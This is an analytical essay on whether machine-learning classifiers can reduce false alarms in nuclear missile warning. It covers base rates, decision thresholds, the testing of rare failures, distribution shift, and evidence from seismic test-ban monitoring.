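Training reduces a classifier's average loss, which can be low even if the classifier always gets one rare kind of event wrong. Suppose that 100,000 training tracks include ten reflections like those that Soviet satellites reported as missiles in 1983, and that the classifier gives all ten a missile score of 0.99. Together they add less than 0.0005 to the average loss, so correcting them would barely reduce it.

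Written rules have blind spots too, and the Soviet system had this same one. But a blind spot in a written rule usually comes from an assumption that somebody made and could have questioned. A learned rule's errors cluster in places nobody chose, where the examples happened to be sparse or misleading.

Retraining can also change which tracks a classifier gets wrong. Mishra and Reiner note that narrow AI systems often need retraining when their environment changes, and Northrop Grumman plans to add new foreign weapons to its filter's training data as they appear. Retraining can change every weight at once. Suppose it changes the three weights in the table to 0.02, 2.6 and 0.04, and the constant to −7.5. The 85-second track now scores 0.46 instead of 0.70 and falls below a threshold of 0.5, although nobody intended to change how tracks like it are classified. Engineers can't assume that the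 new version will pass a test that the old one passed.

| | Written rule | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Source of error | A wrong assumption, or a case that nobody foresaw | Missing, rare or mislabelled examples, or a pattern that holds only in the training data |
| Repeatability | The same input gives the same verdict until someone edits the rule | The same input normally gives the same verdict until someone retrains the classifier, and then any verdict may change |
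| Ease of diagnosis | Usually good, because engineers can find the line that produced the verdict | Often poor, because engineers may see which inputs mattered but not why |
| Ease of repair | Write an exception and test the cases it affects | Find more examples, retrain and repeat all the tests |

The table compares a simple written rule with a large neural network, but real systems are often less far apart. No engineer could have predicted every verdict of NORAD's 1981 computers by reading their millions of instructions. A learned rule with three weights is much easier to understand. So is a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a program selects from the examples and that engineers can print and check.

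Engineers can also probe a large network by changing one input at a time and watching the score. They would soon find that the gas flare's score depends entirely on its duration. They could then add a written rule after the classifier that rejects anything stationary. This would correct the error on the flare without retraining, but it would not correct similar faults they had not yet found.

### Known uses in the United States and China

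According to Mishra and Reiner, planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred software whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. This may be why learned classifiers have entered American missile warning slowly. Missile warning has used automation since at least the 1970s, when the Defense Support Program satellites used automated recognition of infrared signatures (Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*). The Space Force retired the last two of these satellites in September 2026 (Albon 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*).

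In September 2025, Mishra and Reiner still described missile warning as relying on rule-based AI. That month, a warning squadron in Colorado accepted new software for processing data from the infrared satellites. The Space Force's Space Operations Command, which included the squadron, announced that the software would be faster and more accurate but did not mention machine learning.

Sensor fusion seems to be further along. Mishra and Reiner report that NORAD's Pathfinder system combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. They list it under machine learning, but the system they describe gives operators a shared picture rather than a single verdict on whether an attack is under way.

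In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, invited bids for more ambitious software that would identify missile and space threats from radar, video, satellite images and classified intelligence reports. According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the software should produce alerts with confidence scores, preferably within two seconds of receiving the data, and be able to send them to an analyst or directly into automated command systems. The request does not show that the Pentagon already has such software. Hays finds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command.

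China publishes less about its warning system, so much of the evidence comes from technical journals and contracts. Saalman reports that a state-owned missile manufacturer began work on deep learning for target recognition as early as 2015, including ways to combine data from several radars. She also reports that the Chinese military uses the language model DeepSeek for non-combat support. NextGen Defense, a military news site, describes a more recent conventional use, AI meant to help Chinese radars tell real drones from decoys.

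Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI, which found that the writers worried mainly about false negatives, unlike American military analysts. That priority would favour detectors over filters. But Richter and Tom also found later studies from the Chinese air force's Early Warning Academy on suppressing false alarms from infrared satellites, so Chinese engineers are working on both kinds of error. None of this research proves that the methods are in service.

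The clearest report of a working Chinese system describes a prototype that pools launch alerts, tracks and target identifications from many existing sensors. According to The Star's *China deploys prototype of missile defence system with planet-wide coverage* (2025), its developers say that it can monitor a thousand missiles at once. The newspaper's quotation from their technical paper makes a more modest claim, of up to 1,000 data-processing tasks. The developers also plan to train AI on the pooled data, which would combine recordings from many kinds of sensor in one archive.

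## The evidence that machine learning reduces false alarms

Many specialists expect machine learning to reduce false alarms, including some who oppose using it in launch decisions. Hruby and Miller (2021) make this case in some detail in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American think tank. They consider automated retaliation highly risky and want states to avoid it, but they think AI could make today's warning systems faster and more accurate.

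They argue that engineers can only write a rule for a pattern they can describe, whereas a learned classifier can use relationships that nobody has worked out. It could compare the infrared signature of a new event with those of earlier launches from the same place, and combine that comparison with radar tracks and intelligence reports. The classifier might give a low score to an event that passes every separate limit in a written rule, because the combination of readings is unlike any known launch.

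Hruby and Miller also point out that software works continuously and consistently, while people's attention varies. This could matter on a long, uneventful night shift. But they make this point about rule-based software, so it supports automating some of the work without favoring machine learning over written rules.

Machine learning could also help catch faulty equipment. A program that has learned a sensor's normal readings could flag the sensor when its readings become abnormal. Agahi considers this especially useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Some faults can be caught without machine learning, though. After a chip failed in June 1980, NORAD added a conventional program that checked outgoing messages against the data they were based on.

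Machine learning could also give leaders more time to check an alert. Hruby and Miller estimate that leaders have about 15 minutes to respond to an attack by intercontinental missiles. If software analysed the satellite data faster, the alert could go out sooner and leaders could wait longer for a second sensor to confirm it. It is unclear how many minutes this would save. A missile from Russia takes about ten minutes to rise above a radar's horizon, and software can't shorten that. Any time saved would have to come from the analysis of satellite data, which already takes only a few minutes.

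Extra minutes reduce false alarms only if people use them to check the warning. According to Hruby and Miller, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress in February 2020 that missile detection should have a human "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". People would supervise the system instead of making each decision so that it could run at machine speed, which saves time by removing a check. Hruby and Miller also describe sending an alert before a second sensor confirms the launch, if satellites have already detected preparations at the site. Leaders would get as much time as possible, but presumably also more false warnings.

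Studies that Richter and Tom found suggest that Chinese researchers also expect software to reduce false alarms, but the benefit might be greatest in Russia. The Russian system automatically warns the leadership when it registers a launch, and the officer on duty can argue through a separate channel that the warning is a mistake. In the American system, analysts check the alert before it reaches leaders. A better classifier in Russia would prevent errors that people might otherwise catch only after the warning had gone out.

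### False Track Reduction

The best public evidence from missile warning concerns False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, Northrop Grumman's filter for the Space Force. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Anita McCorvey, who managed support for the infrared satellites, proposed it with her team in an internal competition for ideas that would help if a war started that night. The idea won $3 million towards a total budget of $5.4 million.

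At the time, operators were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for each real event. Most of these false alarms, which are sensor tracks that software wrongly treated as possible missiles, never become an attack warning. The filter assesses dozens of features of each track. In a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it cut the false tracks by 80% and discarded no real events.

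Taken literally, the monthly figures mean about five real events and 6,495 false tracks, or one false track every seven minutes. An 80% cut would leave about 1,300 false tracks, or one every 33 minutes, which is still around 240 for each real event.

The ratio is hard to reconcile with Hayes's report that crews at the ground station in Colorado see six to twenty missiles on a quiet shift, which would add up to hundreds a month. The Space Force may have counted only some launches as real events, or used figures from a quieter period. It is probably safer to treat the ratio as a rough indication of the amount of clutter than as a measured error rate.

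The size of the reduction is also uncertain. Northrop Grumman's web page *Ground Systems* gives 70% instead of 80%. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reports the higher figure, but only for tracks from the satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which circle at the same rate as the Earth turns. The system also has sensors in other orbits, and the filter may do better or worse on their data.

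It isn't clear what the filter does with a track it rejects. Sodders says the aim is to reduce the number of false events that operators see, but the developers told C4ISRNET that operators would still see doubtful tracks. The 80% may therefore refer to false tracks that the software labels correctly rather than tracks it removes from the screen.

The public summaries omit how many of the 100,000 tracks were real missiles, which types they were, and whether the developers tested the filter on tracks kept out of its training. A classifier can do very well on examples it was trained on, and even a fair test with no misses can't rule out a small miss rate if few of the tracks were missiles.

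The Space Force expected to accept the filter for operational use by March 2025, but no public record shows that it did. In September 2025, the warning squadron in Colorado accepted processing software from a different company, SciTec. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, did not mention False Track Reduction when it announced the delivery. In November 2026, Agahi still described the filter as software that Northrop Grumman had been developing in 2024 and that could help operators "if successful".

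The filter may have entered service without an announcement, since much about missile warning is secret. The new software may instead have made the filter obsolete, because Northrop Grumman designed it to fit into the older ground stations. In either case, there are no public results from its use on live data.

### Measured comparisons in nuclear-test monitoring

Monitoring for nuclear tests is a similar task with much better public data. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization runs a worldwide network of stations that record seismic waves and sound waves in water and air. Software combines detections from several stations into a list of likely events, most of which are earthquakes. Analysts then delete the false events and add those that the software missed. Their final bulletin gives researchers tens of thousands of checked events a year, and no comparable data are public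 for missile warning.

The organisation's older program, Global Association, divides the Earth's surface into a grid. For each cell, it searches for combinations of detections that an event there could have produced, and it resolves overlaps between candidates using settings that engineers have to tune. A newer program, NET-VISA, starts from the same detections and much the same physics but adds a probability model, not a neural classifier. It uses the analysts' past decisions to estimate how often each station detects an event of a given size and distance, how far arrival times differ from predictions, and how often a station reports noise. It then calculates a likelihood ratio for each candidate event from these estimates.

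*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) puts the reduction in missed events at 60%. The reduction was similar in routine operation from July 2018 to July 2019, when the older program's list contained 70% of the events in the final bulletin and NET-VISA's contained 86%, so the share of missed events fell from 30% to 14%. If anything, this comparison should have favoured the older program, because analysts had started from its list.

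The results for false positives were much less impressive. Of the events on the older list, 56% did not appear in the final bulletin, compared with 53% for NET-VISA. NET-VISA also listed about 16% more events overall, so the number of unconfirmed events was probably slightly higher. Most of the improvement was in catching more events rather than reducing false alarms. The same could happen in a missile warning system if engineers used a better filter to make the system more sensitive.

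Some of the unconfirmed events were real. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023) report that 26% of the events in the analysts' fuller list in 2022 did not enter the final bulletin, which has stricter criteria. They also found that some of NET-VISA's events don't meet those criteria, and that applying the criteria to its output lowers its performance by 5%. Part of its advantage may therefore come from looser rules about what counts as an event.

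The improvement also looks smaller after analysts have reviewed the events. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, 2023) compared bulletins from before and after January 2018, when analysts began using NET-VISA in addition to the older program. The number of events in the analysts' list rose by only about 4.6%, presumably because the analysts had already been finding most of the events that the older program missed.

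The older program detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, so there has been no improvement to measure for nuclear explosions themselves. NET-VISA uses past earthquakes to judge how likely an event is at each location, which raised the concern that it would discount an explosion in a place with no history of earthquakes. In a trial on data from 2013, it gave that year's North Korean test a score of 821.5, and the unusual location lowered the score by only 12.7 points. This is reassuring, but it is evidence from a single large explosion.

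*Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether learning can remove false alarms. It uses the organisation's first automatic list, from which analysts later reject more than 58% of events. Cohen and colleagues trained several classifiers on events from before November 2022, tested them on 61,658 events from the following year, and measured how many false events each classifier rejected when its threshold was set to keep 95% of the real ones.

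| Type of classifier | Information used | False events rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Depth, magnitude and numbers of stations | 30% |
| Weighted sum | The same, plus how well arrival times and signal strengths fit the physics | 35% |
| Weighted sum | The same, plus how plausible it is that each station did or did not detect the event | 59% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | Which stations were working and which detected the event | 64% |
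| Random forest | All of the above | 72% |

Using more information at once helped a great deal, as the optimists would predict. The biggest gain came from checking whether the stations that should have detected an event had done so. The existing software ignores stations that detected nothing, but a human analyst would be suspicious if a station that should have picked up an earthquake had recorded only noise. Researchers had to build this reasoning into the weighted sum. The random forest learned much of it from the raw pattern of detections, but it still did better when it was also given the experts' features.

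If the test year had the same mix of real and false events as the full ten years of data, the best classifier would have removed about 26,000 false events but also about 1,300 real ones. Analysts of seismic data might accept that loss, at least if they could still look through the rejected events, but nobody would accept it in a system that warns of missiles.

Next to these results, an 80% cut in false alarms with no real missile lost looks remarkably good. Rocket plumes may be easier to recognise than weak earthquakes, since a rocket is very hot and climbs predictably. Or the missile study may have included too few hard-to-recognise missiles to reveal any losses. Without a curve showing how many missiles the filter would lose at different thresholds, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

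The seismic work also gives some support to the claim about faulty data. In a conference abstract on the same project, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues report that a classifier gave low scores to many events that analysts had kept. Many of these scores pointed to errors in the data, such as those the software might make when it combines detections. The events scored much higher in the version of the data that analysts had corrected.

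### From fewer false tracks to fewer false warnings

None of these studies measures how often a false warning of attack reaches leaders, who could retaliate by mistake because of it. Operators dismiss most false tracks long before leaders would hear of them.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 false tracks, an experienced operator can easily dismiss 990 and the other 10 look very much like missiles. A filter that removes 800 of the easy ones cuts false tracks by 80% but leaves all 10 difficult ones, which now make up 5% of the false tracks the operator sees instead of 1%. The number of false warnings would stay the same unless the operator used the time saved to examine those 10 more carefully.

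A filter seems fairly likely to remove mostly the false tracks that are easy to recognize. Developers who want it never to discard a missile will set its threshold so that it keeps any track resembling one, and those tracks are also the most likely to mislead a person. But a filter that combines dozens of features may detect differences that people can't see, and so remove some of the difficult tracks too. The published 80% doesn't show which kinds of false track the filter removes, because all of them count equally toward it. It would be more useful to know how many false tracks the filter would have stopped among those that operators once passed up the chain.

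A track filter could prevent only some kinds of false alarm. Northrop Grumman's filter would not have prevented the alarms caused by a training tape in 1979 and a faulty chip in 1980. Because it works on infrared tracks, it also could not have screened out the falling rocket body that a radar detected in October 1979. Of the well-known alarms, the one in 1983, when Soviet satellites reported sunlight as missiles, is probably the closest to what such a filter could catch.

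The missile study also used archived tracks. Such a test can show how the filter would have sorted past clutter, but the clutter is changing. Sodders reports that the Space Force expects additional satellites and world events to increase the number of tracks. Hruby and Miller also count sparse training data among the main risks of AI in early warning, and they doubt that a person would always notice an error in the AI's results. They conclude that AI in current warning systems is likely to be stabilising if states manage the risks, but in 2021 they thought that neither sufficiently understandable systems nor procedures for testing them existed yet.

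The evidence supports using machine learning to clear routine clutter from operators' screens, provided operators can still see what it rejects. This could make mistaken retaliation somewhat less likely, because crews would have more time for difficult cases. It is not yet known whether fewer false warnings would reach a president.

The test-ban organisation ran NET-VISA alongside the older program on live data from July 2017, before all its analysts began using it in January 2018. The Space Force could test a track filter the same way, by recording what it would have done with each event that led to a conference. The Pentagon has at least begun to ask for such comparisons. According to Peck, companies bidding to supply its new threat-identification software should demonstrate "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems, although the results may well be secret.

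## Why rare attacks make alarms hard to trust and classifiers hard to test

Even if a classifier cut false warnings of attack as sharply as the Space Force's filter cut false tracks, a president who received a warning would still have to judge how likely it was to be real. That likelihood depends partly on the classifier and partly on the base rate, which is how often attacks occur.

### How much an alarm proves

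A hypothetical warning system reports every half-hour whether an attack has begun. The chance that an attack begins in any half-hour is one in a million. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 half-hours without an attack.

Over a billion half-hours, there would be about 1,000 attacks. The system would report 990 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so any given alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real.

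Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly. The probability of an attack given an alarm is the probability of an attack with an alarm, divided by the probability of any alarm:

0.99 × 0.000001 / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

The calculation is often easier with odds. The alarm is 9,900 times as likely during an attack as without one (0.99 divided by 0.0001). Multiplying the starting odds of an attack, 1 to a million, by 9,900 gives odds of about 1 to 101 after an alarm.

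| Chance of attack in a half-hour | False alarms per half-hour without an attack | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 4.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 98% |

Even after a fivefold cut in false alarms, more than 95% of alarms in peacetime would still be false. Detecting every attack instead of 99% of them would barely change that share.

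Developers and operators can therefore form opposite opinions of the same machine. Cazares (2015), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, gives the example of a cargo scanner that detects 90 of 100 bombs and wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 harmless items. Its developers see a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, while its operators see that only 15% of alarms are real and may start to respond slowly or ignore them.

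Cazares suggests sending the flagged items to a second, better machine. In the example, this raises the share of alarms that are real to 78%, but the two machines together miss 12 bombs instead of 10. The second machine does well partly because the first has already removed most of the harmless items. Dual phenomenology works on the same principle, as long as the two sensors don't make the same mistakes.

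### The prior is a political judgement

The last two rows of the table could describe a crisis. The sensors are the same and false alarms are as common as before, but leaders have far more reason to believe an alarm, even a false one.

A prior is the probability that someone assigns to an event before seeing new evidence. No sensor can measure the prior for a nuclear attack, and history contains too few cases to estimate it from, so somebody has to judge what the adversary intends.

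Such judgements can differ widely. According to Lundgren's *What Are the Odds* (2013), President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, reportedly put it at 1%. Suppose we spread each estimate evenly over the thirteen days of the crisis and treat all of it as the risk of a Soviet first strike, which exaggerates that risk. An alarm from the invented system would then have been about 90% likely to be real on Kennedy's estimate and 14% on Bundy's.

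Officials still make estimates of this kind. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), American intelligence judged in autumn 2022 that Vladimir Putin was 50% likely to order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The estimate covered battlefield use under one condition, so it is weak evidence about the likelihood of an attack on the United States. But the people receiving a warning of such an attack at that time would have just read the estimate.

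American procedures have roughly accounted for the prior. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote the analyst Bruce Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two of the three justified a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence would already supply one positive sign, so a false alarm from a single sensor could be enough for that assessment. NORAD also worried so much about sabotage that, in a nuclear crisis, it would have treated an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack.

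A learned classifier also has a prior, set by the mix of examples in its training data. Engineers often train on equal numbers of each class, because a classifier can look very accurate on a realistic mix without learning anything. At the Space Force's ratio of 1,200 false alarms to each real event, a program that never reported a missile would be right 99.9% of the time.

A classifier trained on equal numbers of missiles and false tracks scores each new track as if the two were equally common. A score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 1 that the track is a missile. If there are really 1,200 false tracks for every missile, the correct odds are 99 to 1,200, or a probability of about 8%.

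Engineers can correct this by dividing the odds by 1,200, since they can count missiles and false tracks. But they can't count nuclear attacks, so if a program's output is supposed to be the probability of an attack, whoever chooses the correction is making a political judgement, perhaps without realising it. A correction chosen in peacetime would also be wrong in a crisis.

*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* acknowledges that these probabilities may be "fuzzy" because they are based on so little evidence. In the invented example, a leader unsure whether the prior is one in a million or one in 1,000 can't tell whether an alarm is 1% or 91% likely to be real.

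### How sure is sure enough

Even a leader who knew the probability of an attack would need to decide whether it was high enough to act on. Let P be that probability, C_FP the cost of responding to a false alarm, and C_FN the cost of failing to respond to a real attack. The expected cost of responding is (1 − P) × C_FP, and the expected cost of holding back is P × C_FN. Responding is better only if

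P > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

In a regional war, if failing to shelter from a real missile is 999 times as bad as sheltering from a false alarm, soldiers should take shelter whenever the chance of a missile exceeds 0.1%. If a mistaken nuclear retaliation is 99 times as bad as failing to answer a real attack in time, the threshold for retaliating is a 99% chance of a real attack, which none of the alarms in the table would reach.

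People can agree that an alarm is 91% likely to be real and still disagree about what to do. A planner whose country could lose its whole arsenal in a first strike might think the two errors equally bad, which gives a threshold of 50%. If the country had submarines safe at sea, C_FN would be smaller and the threshold higher. Someone who thinks retaliation saves nobody once an attack has begun might put C_FN near zero and never launch on a warning. Others would object that a country known to reason this way is easier to attack. A better classifier can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how bad each error would be.

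A better classifier could make mistaken retaliation more likely. Suppose a leader thinks a mistaken launch is 20 times as bad as a failure to respond, and so launches only if an alarm is at least about 95% likely to be real. In the crisis example, an alarm from the original system is 91% likely to be real, so the leader holds back. After engineers cut false alarms by a factor of five, an alarm is 98% likely to be real, so the leader launches. The chance of a mistaken launch in any half-hour rises from zero to about 1 in 50,000.

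By the leader's own standards this is an improvement, because the leader would respond to about 50 real attacks for every mistaken launch. But the calculation depends on the prior of one in 1,000. If the leader had misread the adversary and the true figure was one in a million, the alarm that seemed 98% certain would have been less than 5% likely to be real.

The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models when an intelligence analyst should warn a decision-maker. The analyst has to balance the risk of a false alert against the risk of a missed one while leaving enough time for the planned response. In nuclear warning, a few more minutes might bring radar confirmation, so whether to wait depends heavily on what a country would lose by the delay.

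### How many trials a safety claim needs

In the example so far, the system's error rates were known. In practice, engineers have to estimate them from tests, which is difficult when failures are supposed to be rare.

If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. So if a system has had no failures in n trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. For example, 30 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

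The Space Force's filter discarded no real events in a study of about 100,000 tracks, but the strength of that result depends on how many of the tracks were real. The mix is unpublished. If it matched the live data that Sodders describes, with one real event per 1,200 false ones, about 83 tracks were real, and the filter's true miss rate could still be up to about 3.6%. At that rate, with five real events a month, the filter would discard one every five or six months on average.

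The developers may well have included more real events than that. If half the tracks were real, the bound would be about 0.006%. But the bound assumes independent trials, and several launches of the same missile from the same site may provide little more evidence than one launch. An archive of recorded tracks also can't include missiles that the existing software never detected.

Showing that a classifier misses only one missile in a million would require about three million independent trials without a miss. Collecting that many would take 50,000 years at five real events a month, or 250 years at 1,000 a month.

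False alarms are easier to test because every half-hour without an attack is a trial. The invented system would raise one or two false alarms a year, so its operators could estimate the rate within a decade. A better system would have to run for about 170 years without a false alarm to show that it raises fewer than one per million half-hours.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using a deliberately cautious bound can lead to poor decisions later. A commander who assumed that a filter missed 3.6% of missiles might lower the detection threshold to compensate and get more false alarms. They recommend a Bayesian estimate that uses all the available information. Without such information, though, the estimate depends on the choice of prior. For 83 trials without a failure, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give average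 failure rates of 1.2% and 0.6%.

Simulation seems an obvious way to make up for the shortage of trials, and developers already use it. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes a classifier and false-data filter for infrared satellites. The developers trained the system on synthetic data and tried it with six Space Force operators.

A computer could run three million simulated launches, but the 3/n bound would then apply only to launches like the simulated ones. Suppose 1% of real launches involve conditions the simulator leaves out, and the classifier misses half of those. Its overall miss rate is then at least 0.5%, however many simulated launches it gets right. Simulation is better for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. Even so, engineers would have found the Soviet error of 1983 through simulation only if they had thought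 to simulate the reflections that caused it.

### Estimates of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to estimate how often false alarms or other mistakes would lead to nuclear war. They have to estimate how often alarms occur and how often leaders would act on them, and the second number is much harder to find.

Barrett and colleagues drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to coincide for the United States or Russia to launch by mistake. They gave each uncertain input a range of values and ran the model 10,000 times with random combinations of those values. The average result was a 2% chance per year of a war starting this way, and the median was 0.9%. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%. Assuming that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis lowers the average to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

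The model assumes that American false alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 still applied in 2013, that Russia's system behaves like the American one, and that false alarms occur independently. It treats one crisis in fifty years as the most likely rate. To estimate the chance that a leader would launch on a serious false alarm, Barrett and colleagues had only one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. They started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and the one decision not to launch lowered the average from one in two to one in three. They found no case during a crisis, so the average for a crisis stayed at one in two. These numbers mostly reflect a lack of evidence, and Barrett and colleagues advise giving more weight to the ranges than to specific values.

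In this model, reducing false alarms doesn't reduce the risk of war in proportion. The model uses the number of past alarms that never reached leaders to estimate how likely the next one is to reach them, so with fewer past alarms there is less evidence that people would stop the next one. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to resolve each alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year even if the number of false alarms stayed the same.

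Lundgren estimates a 35% chance that a mishap would have caused a nuclear war during the Cold War, with a 95% interval from 3.5% to 78%. Lundgren counts the 1983 satellite alarm as a mistake by the Soviet command system, which the officer Stanislav Petrov happened to catch when he reported the alarm as false. Without that incident, the estimate falls to 15%. One could reasonably argue that Petrov was just doing his job well, in which case the lower figure seems closer to the truth.

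Researchers also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh (1985) criticises earlier work by two of the researchers who estimated a 50% risk in a lengthy crisis. They had counted every missile display conference as a false alarm and assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if one took too long to resolve. Marsh points out that conferences had become more frequent partly because of more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new rules for convening them. She concludes that accidental war was not very probable under launch under attack but significantly more likely under launch on warning.

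*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents but does not estimate a probability, because doing so would take too much guesswork and experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war. Hellman, an engineer who has long worked on nuclear risk, thinks even a rough estimate is useful. A risk of one in 100 million a year would be acceptable, but at 1% a year, a nuclear war would be more likely than not within the lifetime of a child born today.

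The absence of an accidental war so far rules out only the highest estimates of the yearly risk. Barrett and colleagues applied the zero-failure bound to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and got an upper limit of 8% a year. The years without one since have lowered the limit to about 6%. If a new classifier cut the true risk from 1% to 0.5% a year, showing from the record alone that the risk was that low would take about 600 years without an accidental war.

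## Attacks and accidents unlike the training data

Test results and confidence bounds apply only to tracks like the ones in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it receives in use. Every warning system experiences some shift because the weather, the satellites and other countries' rockets keep changing, and a nuclear attack would be an extreme case.

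### Three ways the data can change

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) gives the standard definitions, in which X is the input (here, the sensor readings) and Y is the correct label, such as "missile" or "not a missile".

In covariate shift, some readings become more or less common, but each reading is as likely as before to come from a missile. In symbols, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) doesn't. Unusual weather can cause this. Suppose a classifier wrongly reports 0.1% of ordinary background events as missiles, but 5% of those involving bright, high cloud. If 1% of the background events in the test involve such cloud, the false positive rate is about 0.15%. If 40% do in a later season, the rate rises to about 2%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

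A new satellite can also change the inputs by capturing images from a different angle. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how a higher viewing angle shortens vehicles' shadows in radar images. A classifier that learned to recognise tanks partly by their shadows might then misclassify them.

In label shift, missiles become more or less common but look the same as before, so P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. This happens when peace turns to war. Suppose engineers have adjusted a filter for 1,200 false tracks per missile, the Space Force's ratio, and the filter gives a track an 8% chance of being a missile. In a regional war with only ten false tracks per missile, the same track would be about 91% likely to be one. A filter that still used the peacetime adjustment would give it 8% and might discard it.

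In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes because the same readings X come to indicate a different event Y. In 1969 the Soviet Union deployed a missile that could put a nuclear warhead into low orbit before bringing it down on a target. The early part of its flight could resemble a satellite launch. A classifier that had correctly learned to treat such a path as harmless would then have misclassified an attack that followed it.

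Cruise missiles raise a similar problem. Richter and Tom cite a Chinese expert who argued in 2022 that it is virtually impossible to tell whether a Tomahawk in flight carries a conventional or nuclear warhead. The United States retired its nuclear Tomahawks years ago. If it put nuclear warheads on some Tomahawks again, the threat would change without any change in the sensor readings.

A war would probably cause all three kinds of shift at once, with smoke and fires in the images, more missiles, and weapons nobody had seen used before.

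### No examples of the event itself

No state has fired a nuclear-armed missile at another, so nobody has a recording of such an attack. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prove It Before You Use It* that missile launches of any kind are infrequent, which makes an early-warning classifier hard to train and then check. Developers have to rely instead on data from test launches, space launches, regional wars and simulations.

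Tests involve the kinds of missiles an attacker would use, but states usually launch one or a few at a time, from known sites towards known target areas. An attack might involve hundreds at once, perhaps after the attacker had jammed or damaged some sensors. Space launches are plentiful but harmless, and most leave from a few spaceports. Regional wars provide data on real attacks, but mostly with shorter-range missiles whose motors burn out sooner.

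A classifier trained on such an archive may learn how states test missiles as well as what missiles look like. If fifty plumes appearing in the same minute were always a sensor fault in the archive, the training data would support dismissing them, but doing so would be a mistake in a massive attack.

Simulation can in principle fill this gap, but Falcone and colleagues note that a useful simulation needs good intelligence about the adversary's missiles, and that wrong intelligence would bias the training. In their example, a classifier fitted too closely to known Russian and Chinese weapons might misclassify a new North Korean one.

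### A new satellite launcher and a gliding weapon

Shift can cause both false positives and false negatives. Suppose a company begins launching small satellites from a barge in the Pacific. A classifier that distinguishes missiles from satellite launchers was trained on data in which every rocket launched from the open sea was a submarine's missile. It learned a weight of 5 for launches at sea, which multiplies the odds of a missile by e⁵, or about 148. Based on the new rocket's plume and flight path alone, the odds are 10 to 1 that it is a satellite launcher. Adding the weight for a sea launch changes the odds to about 15 to 1 that it is a missile, a score of 0.94.

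The company would presumably announce the launch, but the news might not reach the warning crews, as with Norway's research rocket in 1995.

A new weapon can have the opposite effect. A hypersonic glide weapon rides a rocket at first and then glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, and it can turn on the way. Suppose one burns for 60 seconds and levels off at an altitude of 25 kilometres and a speed of 1.5 kilometres per second. The earlier invented rule, which weighted duration, speed and altitude, gives it

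60 × 0.03 + 1.5 × 2 + 25 × 0.05 − 7 = −0.95

The filter would give the weapon a score of 0.28, below the threshold of 0.5, and label it a false track, mostly because the missiles in its training data climbed higher.

Even a classifier that recognised the rocket could misjudge the threat. Software that assumes a ballistic path might predict an impact in the open sea, where many tests end, but the weapon could later turn towards a base.

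Radar would be slow to correct either mistake, because the curve of the Earth hides low objects. A ground radar can detect a warhead at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres from about 3,400 kilometres away, but it can detect a glider at 40 kilometres from only about 700 kilometres away. A glider flying towards the radar at 3 kilometres per second would reach it about four minutes after being detected.

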